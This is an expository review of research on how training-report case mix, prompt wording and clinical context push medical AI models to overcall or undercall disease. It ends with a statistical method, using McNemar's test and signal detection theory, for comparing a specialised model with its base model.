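Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026) made a similar change in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation*, where they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to write reports on chest CT scans. They used CT-RATE, an archive with about 46,400 training scans and labels for 18 abnormalities.

About 90% of the tokens in the original reports describe normal anatomy. Models trained on these reports reached their best F1 within four passes through the data. Their F1 then fell to about 0.15 as they increasingly generated fluent descriptions of a healthy chest.

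Bumgardner and colleagues' explanation is that the model can predict a normal finding, such as "the trachea is open", from its general knowledge of how reports read, but needs the scan to predict that a particular patient has a pleural effusion. If nine tokens in ten describe normal findings, most of the adjustments during training strengthen the model's reliance on language, and it learns to ignore the image.

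They therefore replaced each report with short descriptions of the abnormalities present, in random order. Normal scans, about 35–40% of the data, stayed in the training set, each with a one-line statement that there were no significant abnormalities. The best F1 rose from 0.304 to 0.427, and the collapse no longer occurred.

Later results from the same project support the explanation. The final stage of training returned to complete reports, so that the model would write like a radiologist. In four of five attempts, F1 was between 0.274 and 0.304, about where it had been before the change. The fifth attempt froze the layers that pass image information to the language model, and F1 stayed at 0.418. Elsewhere the paper gives a smaller drop, from 0.423 to 0.399, for a run without this fix. Bumgardner and colleagues also blanked out the image in a test on 304 scans. This lowered F1 by 57% before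 the final stage and by 45% after it, so training on complete reports seems to have made the model rely somewhat less on the scan. They did not run this test on the earlier models that collapsed.

The evidence for the size of the gain is weaker because the figures come from successive runs, and other settings may have changed between them. For example, the team also froze the language model's adapters after the sixth pass to prevent the same reliance on language, and it is unclear whether it did this in the earlier runs.

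#### Did false findings increase?

Bumgardner and colleagues did not report how often the model described disease on normal scans. F1 is a poor substitute because reporting too much disease can raise it. Based on the published label counts, a program that reported all 18 conditions in every patient would have an average F1 of 0.31, slightly higher than that of the model trained on complete reports.

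The scores for individual conditions do show a bias towards reporting disease. Sensitivity divided by positive predictive value gives the number of positive calls per actual case. In the final model, this ratio is above 1 for 15 of the 18 conditions. The worst is "medical material", such as tubes and implants, with a sensitivity of 0.722 and a positive predictive value of 0.194. The model therefore reported medical material in about 1,140 of 2,984 patients, when only 306 had it. About a third of the patients without medical material were wrongly reported as having it.

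U-VLM, the previous best model on these scans, leans toward undercalling instead, with an average sensitivity of 0.429 and a positive predictive value of 0.491. But it has a different design, and there are no matching figures for Bumgardner and colleagues' own model before the change in text. An early stage of their training also weighted cases of rare conditions up to ten times as heavily as other cases, which could cause overcalling by itself.

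The case mix is not a good explanation for the higher F1, because the normal patients stayed in the training set and the model could still learn their share from how often a report began with the one-line statement. The removal of predictable normal wording fits the results better. Shorter normal reports may also have contributed, since each normal scan now supplied only a handful of words and so had much less influence on training.

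### Adding normal sentences instead

If normal sentences teach a model to ignore the image, adding more of them should make the model worse. Gulluk and Gevaert added normal sentences in *SemEnrich* because they thought chest X-ray reports contained too few normal observations. Their software grouped similar sentences from the training reports, then added normal sentences to each report if they had appeared in other reports alongside content it already had. They trained five language models with and without the additions and did not change the test reports.

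The average F1 for 14 disease labels went from 36.0 to 36.9 (out of 100). Three of the models barely changed or improved by a point or two, one gained 2.6 points, and one lost 1.6. Repeated runs of the same model differed by about two points, so this is no clear change. In a control, Gulluk and Gevaert added the same number of randomly chosen sentences, whether normal or abnormal, and F1 fell to 28.2. Because the number added was the same, the harm in the control came from what the sentences stated.

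Extra normal text does not always suppress the reporting of disease. In Gulluk and Gevaert's study, the additions may have been too few to have that effect, or their variety may have offset it, because the software drew a new set each time a report came up in training. A stable F1 could also hide a drop in false findings and a rise in missed ones. The study's main results do not include a false-finding rate for normal X-rays.

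### Reports written by earlier models

The next experiment produced a strong skew towards normal reports. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied what happens when hospital records fill up with AI-written text and developers train new models on it. They first trained R2GenGPT, an image-and-text model built on Llama-2, on 9,781 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with the radiologists' reports. They then used this model to write a new report for every training image, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new reports. They repeated the cycle until they had four generations trained only on synthetic reports. Every generation used the same real X-rays.

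| | Trained on radiologists' reports | Fourth synthetic generation |
|---|---|---|
| "No acute findings" despite serious disease | 13.3% | 40.3% |
| Average sensitivity for five serious findings | 80% | 8% |
| Reports with invented content | about 20% | about 20% |
| Distinct reports | 96.2% | 0.9% |
| Distinct words | 8,186 | 94 |

By the last generation, about 95% of the reports described a normal chest, the opposite of a disease-heavy archive, so each new model would have learned that almost everyone is healthy. The software probably sped this up because it searched for a highly probable report for each image instead of sampling. This exaggerated any lean towards normal reports, and the next model then trained on the exaggerated mix.

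However, the patients stayed the same while the synthetic reports described sick patients as healthy, so the later models learned from incorrect reports as well as a skewed mix. The skewed mix alone should not hide obvious disease. Raising the share of normal reports from 40% to 95% multiplies the odds of "normal" by about 28, and a large pleural effusion is strong enough evidence to overcome that. Yet sensitivity for pleural effusion fell from 83% to nearly zero. Fewer than one report in a hundred was distinct, and the models had largely stopped responding to the image.

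The loss of variety in wording is therefore a large confound, and the errors in the synthetic reports are another. Average report length is not a confound because it stayed at about 68 words, although the lengths became much more uniform.

The stable rate of invented content includes anatomically impossible descriptions as well as findings with no basis in the image, so it is not a false-positive rate for healthy patients. If 95% of the reports were normal, at most about 5% could have named a disease that was absent, so most of the 20% must have been other kinds of invented content.

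Some of the other figures conflict. He and colleagues give the initial share of normal reports as 40.1% in one place and 60% in another. They also say that the last generation reported pneumothorax in 95.2% of images, while 95.2% of its reports were normal. A counting error could explain the match. When scoring sensitivity, they checked for a negation only in the 30 characters before a disease name. In a standard sentence such as "no focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "no" comes more than 30 characters before "pneumothorax", so this check would miss it. If they counted pneumothorax the same way, a model that wrote this sentence for every image would appear to diagnose pneumothorax in every image.

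In a related text-only experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-2 on MIMIC-CXR reports. By the fourth generation of synthetic reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample they examined, while pneumonia, effusion and enlarged hearts remained. Rare diagnoses can therefore disappear from a training set even if no one deliberately removes them.

### Models specialised in fractures

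Fractures are also rare in ordinary archives. In *ChexFract*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) built a training set devoted to them. They used GPT-4o to extract every sentence about a chest fracture from the training portions of five X-ray archives, producing 18,710 image-sentence pairs. They trained a general model, Phi-3.5 Vision, on these pairs, using image encoders (the components that turn an X-ray into numbers) from two radiology models, MAIRA-2 and CheXagent.

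Nechaev and colleagues have separate labels for sentences that report a fracture and sentences that rule one out, but they do not state how many of the 18,710 sentences have each label. The share of each in the training set is therefore unknown.

They do not give a false-fracture rate either, but it can be calculated from their other scores. The test set had 2,921 MIMIC-CXR reports, 154 of which described a fracture. The published accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value are consistent only if fractures made up about 37% of the cases scored, so about 420 reports were scored, presumably those in which the radiologist either described a fracture or ruled one out. The counts below are based on this estimate. The specialised models shown are those whose encoders were also trained on fractures and left adjustable throughout.

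| Model | Fractures found, of 154 | False fractures, of about 266 |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, unmodified | 7 (5%) | 2 (1%) |
| Fracture model with MAIRA-2 encoder, original sentences | 79 (51%) | 22 (8%) |
| Fracture model with MAIRA-2 encoder, standardised sentences | 90 (58%) | 42 (16%) |
| CheXagent, unmodified | 38 (25%) | 10 (4%) |
| Fracture model with CheXagent encoder, original sentences | 55 (36%) | 8 (3%) |
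| Fracture model with CheXagent encoder, standardised sentences | 75 (49%) | 25 (9%) |

The models with the MAIRA-2 encoder found many more fractures than MAIRA-2 itself and also reported many more that were absent, as expected from a fracture-heavy training set. But the fracture model with the CheXagent encoder and original sentences found more real fractures than CheXagent and reported slightly fewer false ones, so specialisation does not have to increase overcalling.

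The comparison with the unmodified models is also unequal, because the specialised models write only about the bones, while MAIRA-2 reports on the whole chest and may not mention them. Leaving them out counts as reporting no fracture.

The comparisons among the specialised models are more informative, because their training images and fracture labels were the same. For half of these models, Nechaev and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the training sentences to fit a standard template for each part of the skeleton. In six of eight matched pairs, the model trained on standardised sentences reported more fractures in total. With the MAIRA-2 encoder shown in the table, false fractures rose from 22 to 42, although the mix of normal and abnormal cases had not changed.

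The treatment of the image encoder had an even larger effect. The specialised models reported between 5 and 132 fractures in the same 420 cases, and those that reported the fewest fractures used an original encoder that stayed frozen during training. Wording and the ability to read the image therefore explain most of the differences among these models. The case mix may have contributed to the rise over MAIRA-2, but this can't be checked because the composition of the training set is unknown.

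False positives would matter more in routine use, where fractures are rarer. If the 16% rate applied to all 2,767 test reports without a fracture, the model would report about 440 false fractures alongside the 90 real ones. Its positive predictive value would be 17%, compared with the 68% that Nechaev and colleagues measured.

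## Do general-purpose models already lean towards disease?

A specialised model that overcalls, or reports disease in healthy patients, may have inherited the tendency from its base model. If it overcalls in 60% of healthy patients and its base model already did so in 55%, fine-tuning on skewed reports explains only about five points of the error. Several studies have found overcalling in general-purpose models that had no further training on a hospital's reports, though others have found the opposite tendency. None varied the training data, so they can show that a model leans towards or away from disease, but not that the mix of cases in its training data caused it.

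### Diagnoses without an image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, but attached no image. Each prompt began with a line stating that there was one attachment, which imitates the format software uses when a user uploads a picture. It then named a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology slide or a skin mole. They ran each of the five prompts 200 times with different random seeds.

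The most common answers included "normal" and a combined category of refusals, empty replies and remarks that the image was missing, but diseases were more common in total. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a severe type of heart attack called STEMI, all of which need prompt action.

The models answered without seeing the image, as in *ReportQA*, so their answers reflect only prior expectations. Some lean towards disease may be reasonable. For example, doctors usually take tissue for a pathology slide because they suspect disease. Frequently reading an unseen ECG as a heart attack is harder to justify, since most ECGs don't show one.

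The wording of the request also matters, since asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages a model to name a disease. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it wrote a normal report. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro to check a missing MRI for signs of a stroke, it described a large stroke. These are single examples from different models, but they fit the idea that a question's wording can lead a model towards a particular answer.

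In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tried nearly the same prompt on three newer models, with and without a description of the patient. Without the description, the models usually declined to diagnose. Claude Opus 4.7 always declined, while GPT-5.4 named a condition in 11% of the chest X-ray requests and 19% of the mole requests. When the prompt included the patient's age, sex and race, GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis about half the time. Across all models and prompts, the diagnosis rate was 18%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. The lower rates do not prove that newer models are better, because Vohra's models had to fill in a form with a field for whether an image was present, which may have made them more likely to detect that it was missing.

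When GPT-5.4 did diagnose a chest X-ray, its most common answer was an abnormality for all 12 patient descriptions. For 32-year-old Black patients, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of runs. Vohra notes that sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so either a bias from training or accurate knowledge of prevalence would make the model name it more often for them. But sarcoidosis is uncommon in every group, so accurate knowledge of prevalence would not lead the model to name it that often. For moles, however, the model's most common answer for younger patients was a benign mole.

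### False findings on normal chest X-rays

*HalluCXR* measures overcalling more directly, because its models had real images. It gave six models 856 frontal chest X-rays selected from MIMIC-CXR, including 153 normal ones. Each model received three prompts per X-ray: a request to describe all the findings, a yes/no question about one finding, and a request for a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. This produced 15,408 answers. A program searched them for disease names, allowing for negations, and compared the results with labels extracted from the radiologists' reports.

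| Model | Answers with a false finding, normal X-rays | False findings per missed finding, all X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 5.8 |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 1.2 |
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 0.6 |

The last column is calculated from the published error counts. A judging model produced those counts for every system except GPT-5.1. Unlike the other systems, BiomedCLIP is a medical model and compares the image with a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. It also missed more findings than it invented, so its low rate on normal X-rays partly reflects a general tendency to report too few findings.

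The rates for normal X-rays combine all three prompts, two of which make false findings more likely. A differential diagnosis is a list of possible diseases, so for a normal X-ray it will almost inevitably include some that are absent. The yes/no questions lead any model that tends to answer "yes" to report false findings, because the right answer for a normal X-ray is always "no". LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" almost regardless of the image, which alone would account for about 33 of the 69 percentage points in its rate.

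Gemini 3 Flash also tended to answer "yes", but the prompts cannot explain its whole error rate. Even if it had failed every yes/no question and every differential on the normal X-rays, it would still have had to report a false finding in at least 67% of its open descriptions to reach an overall error rate of 89.1%. By contrast, GPT-5.1's 54.0% error rate could in principle come entirely from the yes/no and differential prompts.

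Some of MIMIC-CXR's "no finding" labels are wrong, so a few of the 153 patients may have had real findings, but that could not plausibly explain false findings in more than half the answers.

#### Common and rare findings

The models over-reported common conditions and missed rare ones. The most frequent false findings were lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They most often missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8% of cases), fracture (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%).

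*HalluCXR* attributes this pattern to frequencies learned in training. A skewed prior would produce it, but this explanation is also untested, and the commercial models' training data are not public. Rare findings may also be harder to see. A fracture can be a hairline in one rib, while "opacity" covers almost any pale patch in the lung. There were also only 18 fractures and 21 cases of pneumothorax, and mistakes in extracting those labels could raise the apparent miss rate.

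Combining the models' votes removed many false findings but also missed more real ones, so at least some of the errors differed from model to model. A shared prior would tend to make the models err in the same places. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.82 and was highest between Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT.

### Brain scans from patients with cancer

The most extreme overcalling comes from a small hospital study, *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*. Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 brain MRI examinations from cancer patients in Cologne. Half of the examinations showed a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere in the body. For each examination, the models received two images of the same brain slice, the patient's history and the referring doctor's question.

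Both models reported a lesion in all 50 examinations that had one, for a sensitivity of 100%. But GPT-4o also reported disease in 46 of the 50 without metastases, and Claude in 48, so their specificities were 8% and 4%. A positive report from GPT-4o had a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 (100% divided by 92%) and thus barely changed the odds of a metastasis.

The perfect sensitivity is also weak evidence that the images were read correctly, because a program that reported a metastasis every time would achieve it without examining them. GPT-4o placed the lesion on the correct side of the brain in 62% of cases and Claude in 76%, while guessing would be correct about half the time.

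Nelles and colleagues suggest several reasons for the false reports. Every history mentioned a cancer that often spreads to the brain. The models were asked whether any pathological findings were visible and, if so, how large the lesion was. A single slice also gave the models much less information than a radiologist would have. The study cannot separate these influences because the models always received the history and images together, with the same prompt. In earlier work that Nelles and colleagues cite, clinical context raised GPT-4V's accuracy on 206 routine images from 8.3% to 29.1%, but also increased the number of invented findings.

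A related problem is a correct diagnosis without the evidence to support it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this "overdiagnosis without understanding" in *DrVD-Bench*. They gave 19 models multiple-choice questions about medical images, and many scored higher on diagnosis than on recognising the lesion. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48% on diagnosis and 41% on lesions. This comparison of two accuracy scores does not count diseases named in healthy people, so it does not measure overcalling, despite the name.

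One task comes closer to testing this. Zhou and colleagues digitally erased lesions from CT scans and tested whether the models could tell. o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than chance, though they scored 52% and 71% on CT diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues think that models learn to jump from an image to a diagnosis because the reports they train on give the conclusion without the intermediate steps. The study does not test this explanation, which concerns how reports are written rather than how many describe disease.

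### Models of late 2026

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those above, but the problem remains. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 on 80 synthetic photographs of patients. Forty showed a sign of disease, such as chickenpox blisters, and the other 40 showed the same people with something similar but mostly harmless, such as pimples. The models described each photograph alone, then again alongside a real chest X-ray that suggested the disease.

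| Model | False findings, harmless photo alone | False findings, same photo with X-ray | Missed signs, disease photo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% | 27.5% |

With the photograph alone, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon made many more false reports than misses, while Claude Fable 5.1 made both errors at about the same rate. Banerjee and colleagues deliberately chose harmless features that look like disease, so these rates should not be expected in a clinic. The margins of error are also wide, because each group had only 40 photographs. For example, the 25% for Claude Fable 5.1 has a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 41%.

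The comparison between the second and third columns is stronger evidence, because the photograph stays the same and only the context changes. The extra false findings usually matched the X-ray. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish when given only the photograph. With an X-ray showing fluid around the lungs added, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which would fit a rare syndrome that affects both the nails and the lungs. The X-ray makes that syndrome more likely, but it doesn't change what the photograph shows. Context can therefore cause overcalling without any change in the model's training. The increase in false findings was clear for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but could be chance for Gemini 4 Argon.

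Results on more ordinary clinical tasks are less dramatic. *RESPClinBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on decisions in respiratory medicine, flagged overdiagnosis in 10.8% of 1,372 answers on one task and 18.1% of 2,989 on another. But an overdiagnosis rate can show a lean towards disease only when compared with the rate of missed disease.

### Models that lean towards "no"

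Some general-purpose models lean away from disease, at least on yes/no questions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,852 questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. The correct answer was "yes" for about 60% of them, but Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "yes" to only 8.4%. Given random noise or a photograph of a cat instead of the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B answered "no" whenever they gave an answer.

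The undercalling in *SUP-MIMIC*, mentioned earlier, is another example. Its text models received measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and had to decide whether a named diagnosis applied. Llama 3.3 70B identified the diagnosis in 36% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 80% of those who didn't. A lean towards "no" is more reasonable here because the test covered 200 diagnoses, and any one of them is unlikely in a given patient.

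Whether a model overcalls or undercalls disease depends on the model as well as on whether the request is open or yes/no. On the same yes/no questions in *HalluCXR*, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT tended to answer "yes" and Qwen2-VL tended to answer "no". A test with one prompt may therefore miss a bias or get its direction wrong.

### Where the lean could come from

Prompts that presuppose a finding explain part of the overcalling, but Gemini 3 Flash's open descriptions suggest that they don't explain all of it. However, the prompt for those descriptions also asked for the location and severity of findings, and a normal X-ray has no findings.

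Models may also lean towards disease because they learn caution. Developers train them on human preferences, and people may prefer an answer that raises a possible cancer to one that dismisses it. If caution were the main cause, models should lean most towards diseases that are dangerous to miss. The heart attacks and melanomas in Asadi and colleagues' results fit this, but the results in *HalluCXR* do not. The models missed most cases of pneumothorax, which can be fatal within minutes when large, but reported enlarged hearts that were not there. This is only limited evidence against the explanation, because a cautious model could still miss a pneumothorax if it failed to detect the thin line of air.

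The text that models learn from before medical fine-tuning may also be skewed. People mostly discuss a scan online because something was wrong with it, and the same is true of published case reports. This would have the same effect as a skewed archive, only earlier in training. Vohra's results give some indirect support. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When it said "skin lesion" instead, Claude declined all 100 times. Knowledge of how common melanoma is should not depend so heavily on the wording, but an association learned from text could. GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed in a similar test, so the effect is not general.

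Finally, a general-purpose model may already have learned from the archives used to make specialised ones. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered medical image questions more accurately without the images if the prompt named the dataset they came from, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to those datasets. The same team fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with every image removed, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same collection. The wording of the questions provided clues, so the score is not evidence of a lean towards disease. But if a base model has already learned from an archive, its answers may partly reflect the archive's mix of cases, and comparing it with a specialised model would understate how much bias the reports can cause.

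## How can a specialised model be compared with its base model to find the bias?

Running a specialised model and its base model on the same cases under the same conditions shows how much of a bias was inherited, because a consistent difference between their answers has to come from the further training. The test has six steps:

1. Obtain the exact base model that the developers started from.
2. Give both models the same prompt, decoding settings and answer format.
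3. Assemble normal cases, clearly diseased cases, ambiguous cases, and cases with no evidence at all.
4. Run both models on every case.
5. Compare how often each model names disease, which errors it makes, and what probabilities it gives the possible answers.
6. Repeat the comparison at the prevalence of the clinic where the model will be in use.

### The right base model

Developers often release several versions of a general-purpose model under similar names. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists the base models of 12 medical models. For example, OpenBioLLM-8B is based on Llama-3-8B, while Med42-v2-8B is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions.

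Comparing the specialised model with the wrong version of its base model would mix the effects of medical training with those of instruction training, which can be large. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six general models before and after instruction training. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and one version of the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. By Bayes' rule, going from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" (the natural logarithm of the odds) by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before instruction training, the models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average. Afterwards, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. Instruction training can therefore change how strongly a model responds to prevalence before it is trained on any medical reports.

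If the documentation does not name the base model, a statistical test can help identify it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the specialised model, the suspected base model and several unrelated models, and count how often each model's first output token matches the specialised model's. The suspected base model passes if it matches significantly more often than every unrelated model does. In trials with more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test identified were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. However, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship. A model closely related to the true base model, such as its instruction-following version, might also pass.

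### Prompt, decoding and answer format

The wording of a prompt can affect the answers as much as training does. In Laubrock's study, one model labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI-written when the prompt listed the two possible answers in one order, and 0% when the order was reversed. Laubrock therefore used both orders and averaged the results.

A tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question can also look like a diagnostic bias. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models whether using a certain tool was wise in a given situation, and then the reverse, such as whether using it was a mistake. Four models had seemed reluctant to use tools mainly because they tended to answer "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for this tendency. A radiology test could pair "Does this X-ray show pneumonia?" with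 "Is this X-ray free of pneumonia?" A model that leans towards disease will tend to answer "yes" and then "no", while one that leans towards "yes" will answer "yes" to both.

The prompt should not suggest which answer to expect. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested image models on typical and atypical anatomy. The models were usually more accurate on typical images, but when the prompt stated that the anatomy was probably atypical, accuracy fell on typical images and rose on atypical ones, reversing the gap.

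A test for bias needs to give both models identical prompts, since a difference in wording could create the shift it is meant to detect. Researchers comparing the models' abilities, however, have a good reason to use different prompts. Jeong and colleagues selected the best prompt for each model separately, and *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) shows that tuning the prompt for the medical model alone can exaggerate the benefit of medical training. A sensible compromise is to choose several neutral wordings in advance and give all of them to both models.

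Jeong and colleagues decoded the models' answers both by letting them write freely, always taking the most probable token, and by allowing only the answer letters. Allowing only letters makes the results easy to score, but it hides refusals and may not match what the model would write freely. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on a broad multiple-choice exam by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. For Mistral-7B the two scores were almost equal. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found large mismatches in instruction-tuned models, and warns that the first token is especially unreliable when a model is likely to refuse. If fine-tuning changes how a model phrases its answers, a first-token comparison could make that look like a change in diagnosis. It is safer to collect both the written answers and the probabilities, and check that they agree.

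A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with identical settings, because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the batch in which a request runs (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026, *When LLMs get significantly worse*). Running the base model twice gives an estimate of this noise.

### Choosing the cases

A model that overcalls, or reports disease that isn't there, can score well on a test set without healthy patients. Lotfinia and colleagues included 452 questions that each asked about a finding present in the X-ray. A program that always answered "yes" would score 100% on them, and a medical language model that received only the question scored 91.8%. A test set needs normal cases to measure overcalling and diseased cases to measure undercalling.

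Ambiguous cases matter because a learned prior has the most influence where the evidence is weakest. An X-ray alone may not show whether one of these patients has pneumonia, but later tests can establish how many in the group had it. A model that diagnoses pneumonia much more often than that is overdiagnosing it, even if each answer looks defensible.

Evidence-free cases go further by removing the findings, so that the answers reflect only prior expectations. For text models, a case might give a patient's age and complaint but no findings. Reif and Schwartz (2024) describe more extreme versions in *Beyond Performance*, which replace the whole input with "N/A" or random words from the task. For image-and-text models, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares the real image with a blank one, a version with shuffled pixels, no image, and a similar-looking image from another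 case.

These substitutes are not equivalent. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested seven models on three sets of yes/no questions about medical images. For each substitute, they calculated two quantities:

shift = |share of "yes" with the substitute − share of "yes" with the real image|

agreement = share of questions with the same answer in both conditions

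| Input | "Yes" answers | Average shift, in percentage points | Agreement with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 48.7% | – | – |
| No image | 49.6% | 13.1 | 60.4% |
| Black image | 30.4% | 21.4 | 57.3% |
| Unrelated medical image | 29.4% | 19.3 | 61.9% |

Removing the image barely changed the overall share of "yes" answers, yet the average shift was 13 points. The average shift is calculated without regard to direction, so increases for some models and question sets must have cancelled out decreases for others in the overall share. A test for diagnostic bias should record the direction of each shift as well as its size.

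Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar difference within a single model. Qwen3-VL-32B never answered "yes" when given random noise, but it answered "yes" to 30.5% of questions about findings when given no image. Noise may therefore act as a cue that no finding is present. Using several substitutes for the image makes it less likely that a difference between the base and specialised models comes from how they handle one odd input.

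A model should usually decline to answer a case that contains no evidence, so abstentions should be counted separately. A model may remark that the image is missing and still answer, so the remark alone should not count as an abstention. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model noted that the image was blank in 35 of 60 exam questions but declined to answer only four to six of them. The prompt also affects how often a model abstains. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) masked the lesion in 200 skin images, and the medical model MedGemma-4B still diagnosed 88% of them, defaulting to a common skin cancer. When the prompt asked for a description first, it abstained in 72%.

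The patient details should also be the same for both models, since age, sex and race affected the diagnoses in Vohra's tests without images.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital gives both models the same 200 normal and 200 diseased chest X-rays.

| | Base model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cases called diseased | 20 of 200 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
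| Diseased cases called diseased | 150 of 200 (75%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Correct answers overall | 330 of 400 (82.5%) | 330 of 400 (82.5%) |

Judging by accuracy alone, fine-tuning would seem to have changed nothing. Dong and colleagues give a real example from a test of when to use a software tool. Two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it in most cases.

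#### Is the difference due to chance?

Among the 200 normal cases, both models overcall the same 14. The base model alone overcalls another 6, and the specialised model alone another 36. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the models disagree:

(36 − 6)² / (36 + 6) = 21.4

If fine-tuning had not changed the rate of overcalling, the 42 disagreements should split roughly evenly. The statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and would reach 21.4 about four times in a million. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test that treats each disagreement as a coin toss. The chance of at least 36 heads in 42 tosses is about 1.4 in a million, or twice that if the test allows for a shift in either direction.

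Comparing the models case by case matters because both tend to get the same cases wrong. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for two models with about 50% accuracy whose scores differ on 10% of questions, treating the results as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the accuracy gap by a factor of about 2.2, which could make a real difference look like chance.

McNemar's test should be run separately on normal and diseased cases. The specialised model gets 30 fewer normal cases right and 30 more diseased cases right, so testing accuracy on all 400 cases together would give a statistic of zero.

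#### Better at recognising disease, or readier to name it?

Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each case provides some amount of evidence for disease and that the model names disease when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence in diseased and healthy cases, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. The model is biased against naming disease if c is positive and towards it if c is negative.

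If H is the share of diseased cases called diseased and F is the share of healthy cases called diseased, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.9) is 1.282. Proportions below one half give negative values.

| | z(H) | z(F) | Discrimination, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
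| Base model | 0.674 | −1.282 | 1.96 | +0.30 |
| Specialised model | 1.282 | −0.674 | 1.96 | −0.30 |

The specialised model is more likely than its base model to diagnose disease, but it is no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Its lower threshold explains both its higher sensitivity and its extra false alarms. With 200 cases in each group, the margin of error is about 0.3 for each d′ (discrimination) and 0.15 for each c (threshold). The shift in threshold is therefore clear, but this comparison could miss a small change in discrimination.

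The shift can also be expressed in the odds used earlier for Bayes' rule. In this theory, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e raised to the power d′ × c, so it falls from about 1.8 to 0.55. The specialised model behaves as if its odds of disease were 3.3 times as high as the base model's, which is equivalent to raising the assumed prevalence from 36% to 64%.

The theory is only an approximation. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the criterion changed by 1.19 on average, but discrimination, which should have stayed the same, also changed by 0.14. Dong and colleagues point out that a criterion also depends on the test cases. If a hospital replaced its diseased cases with more obvious ones, the midpoint and c would both change, even if the model stayed the same. The values are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same cases.

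#### What would happen at the clinic?

Half of the test cases are diseased, but suppose 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, the base model would find 75 of the 100 who are sick and give false diagnoses to 90 of the 900 who are healthy. Its positive predictive value would be 75/165, or 45%. The specialised model would find 90 sick patients but give 225 false diagnoses, for a positive predictive value of 90/315, or 29%. It would find 15 more sick patients than the base model but give 135 more false diagnoses.

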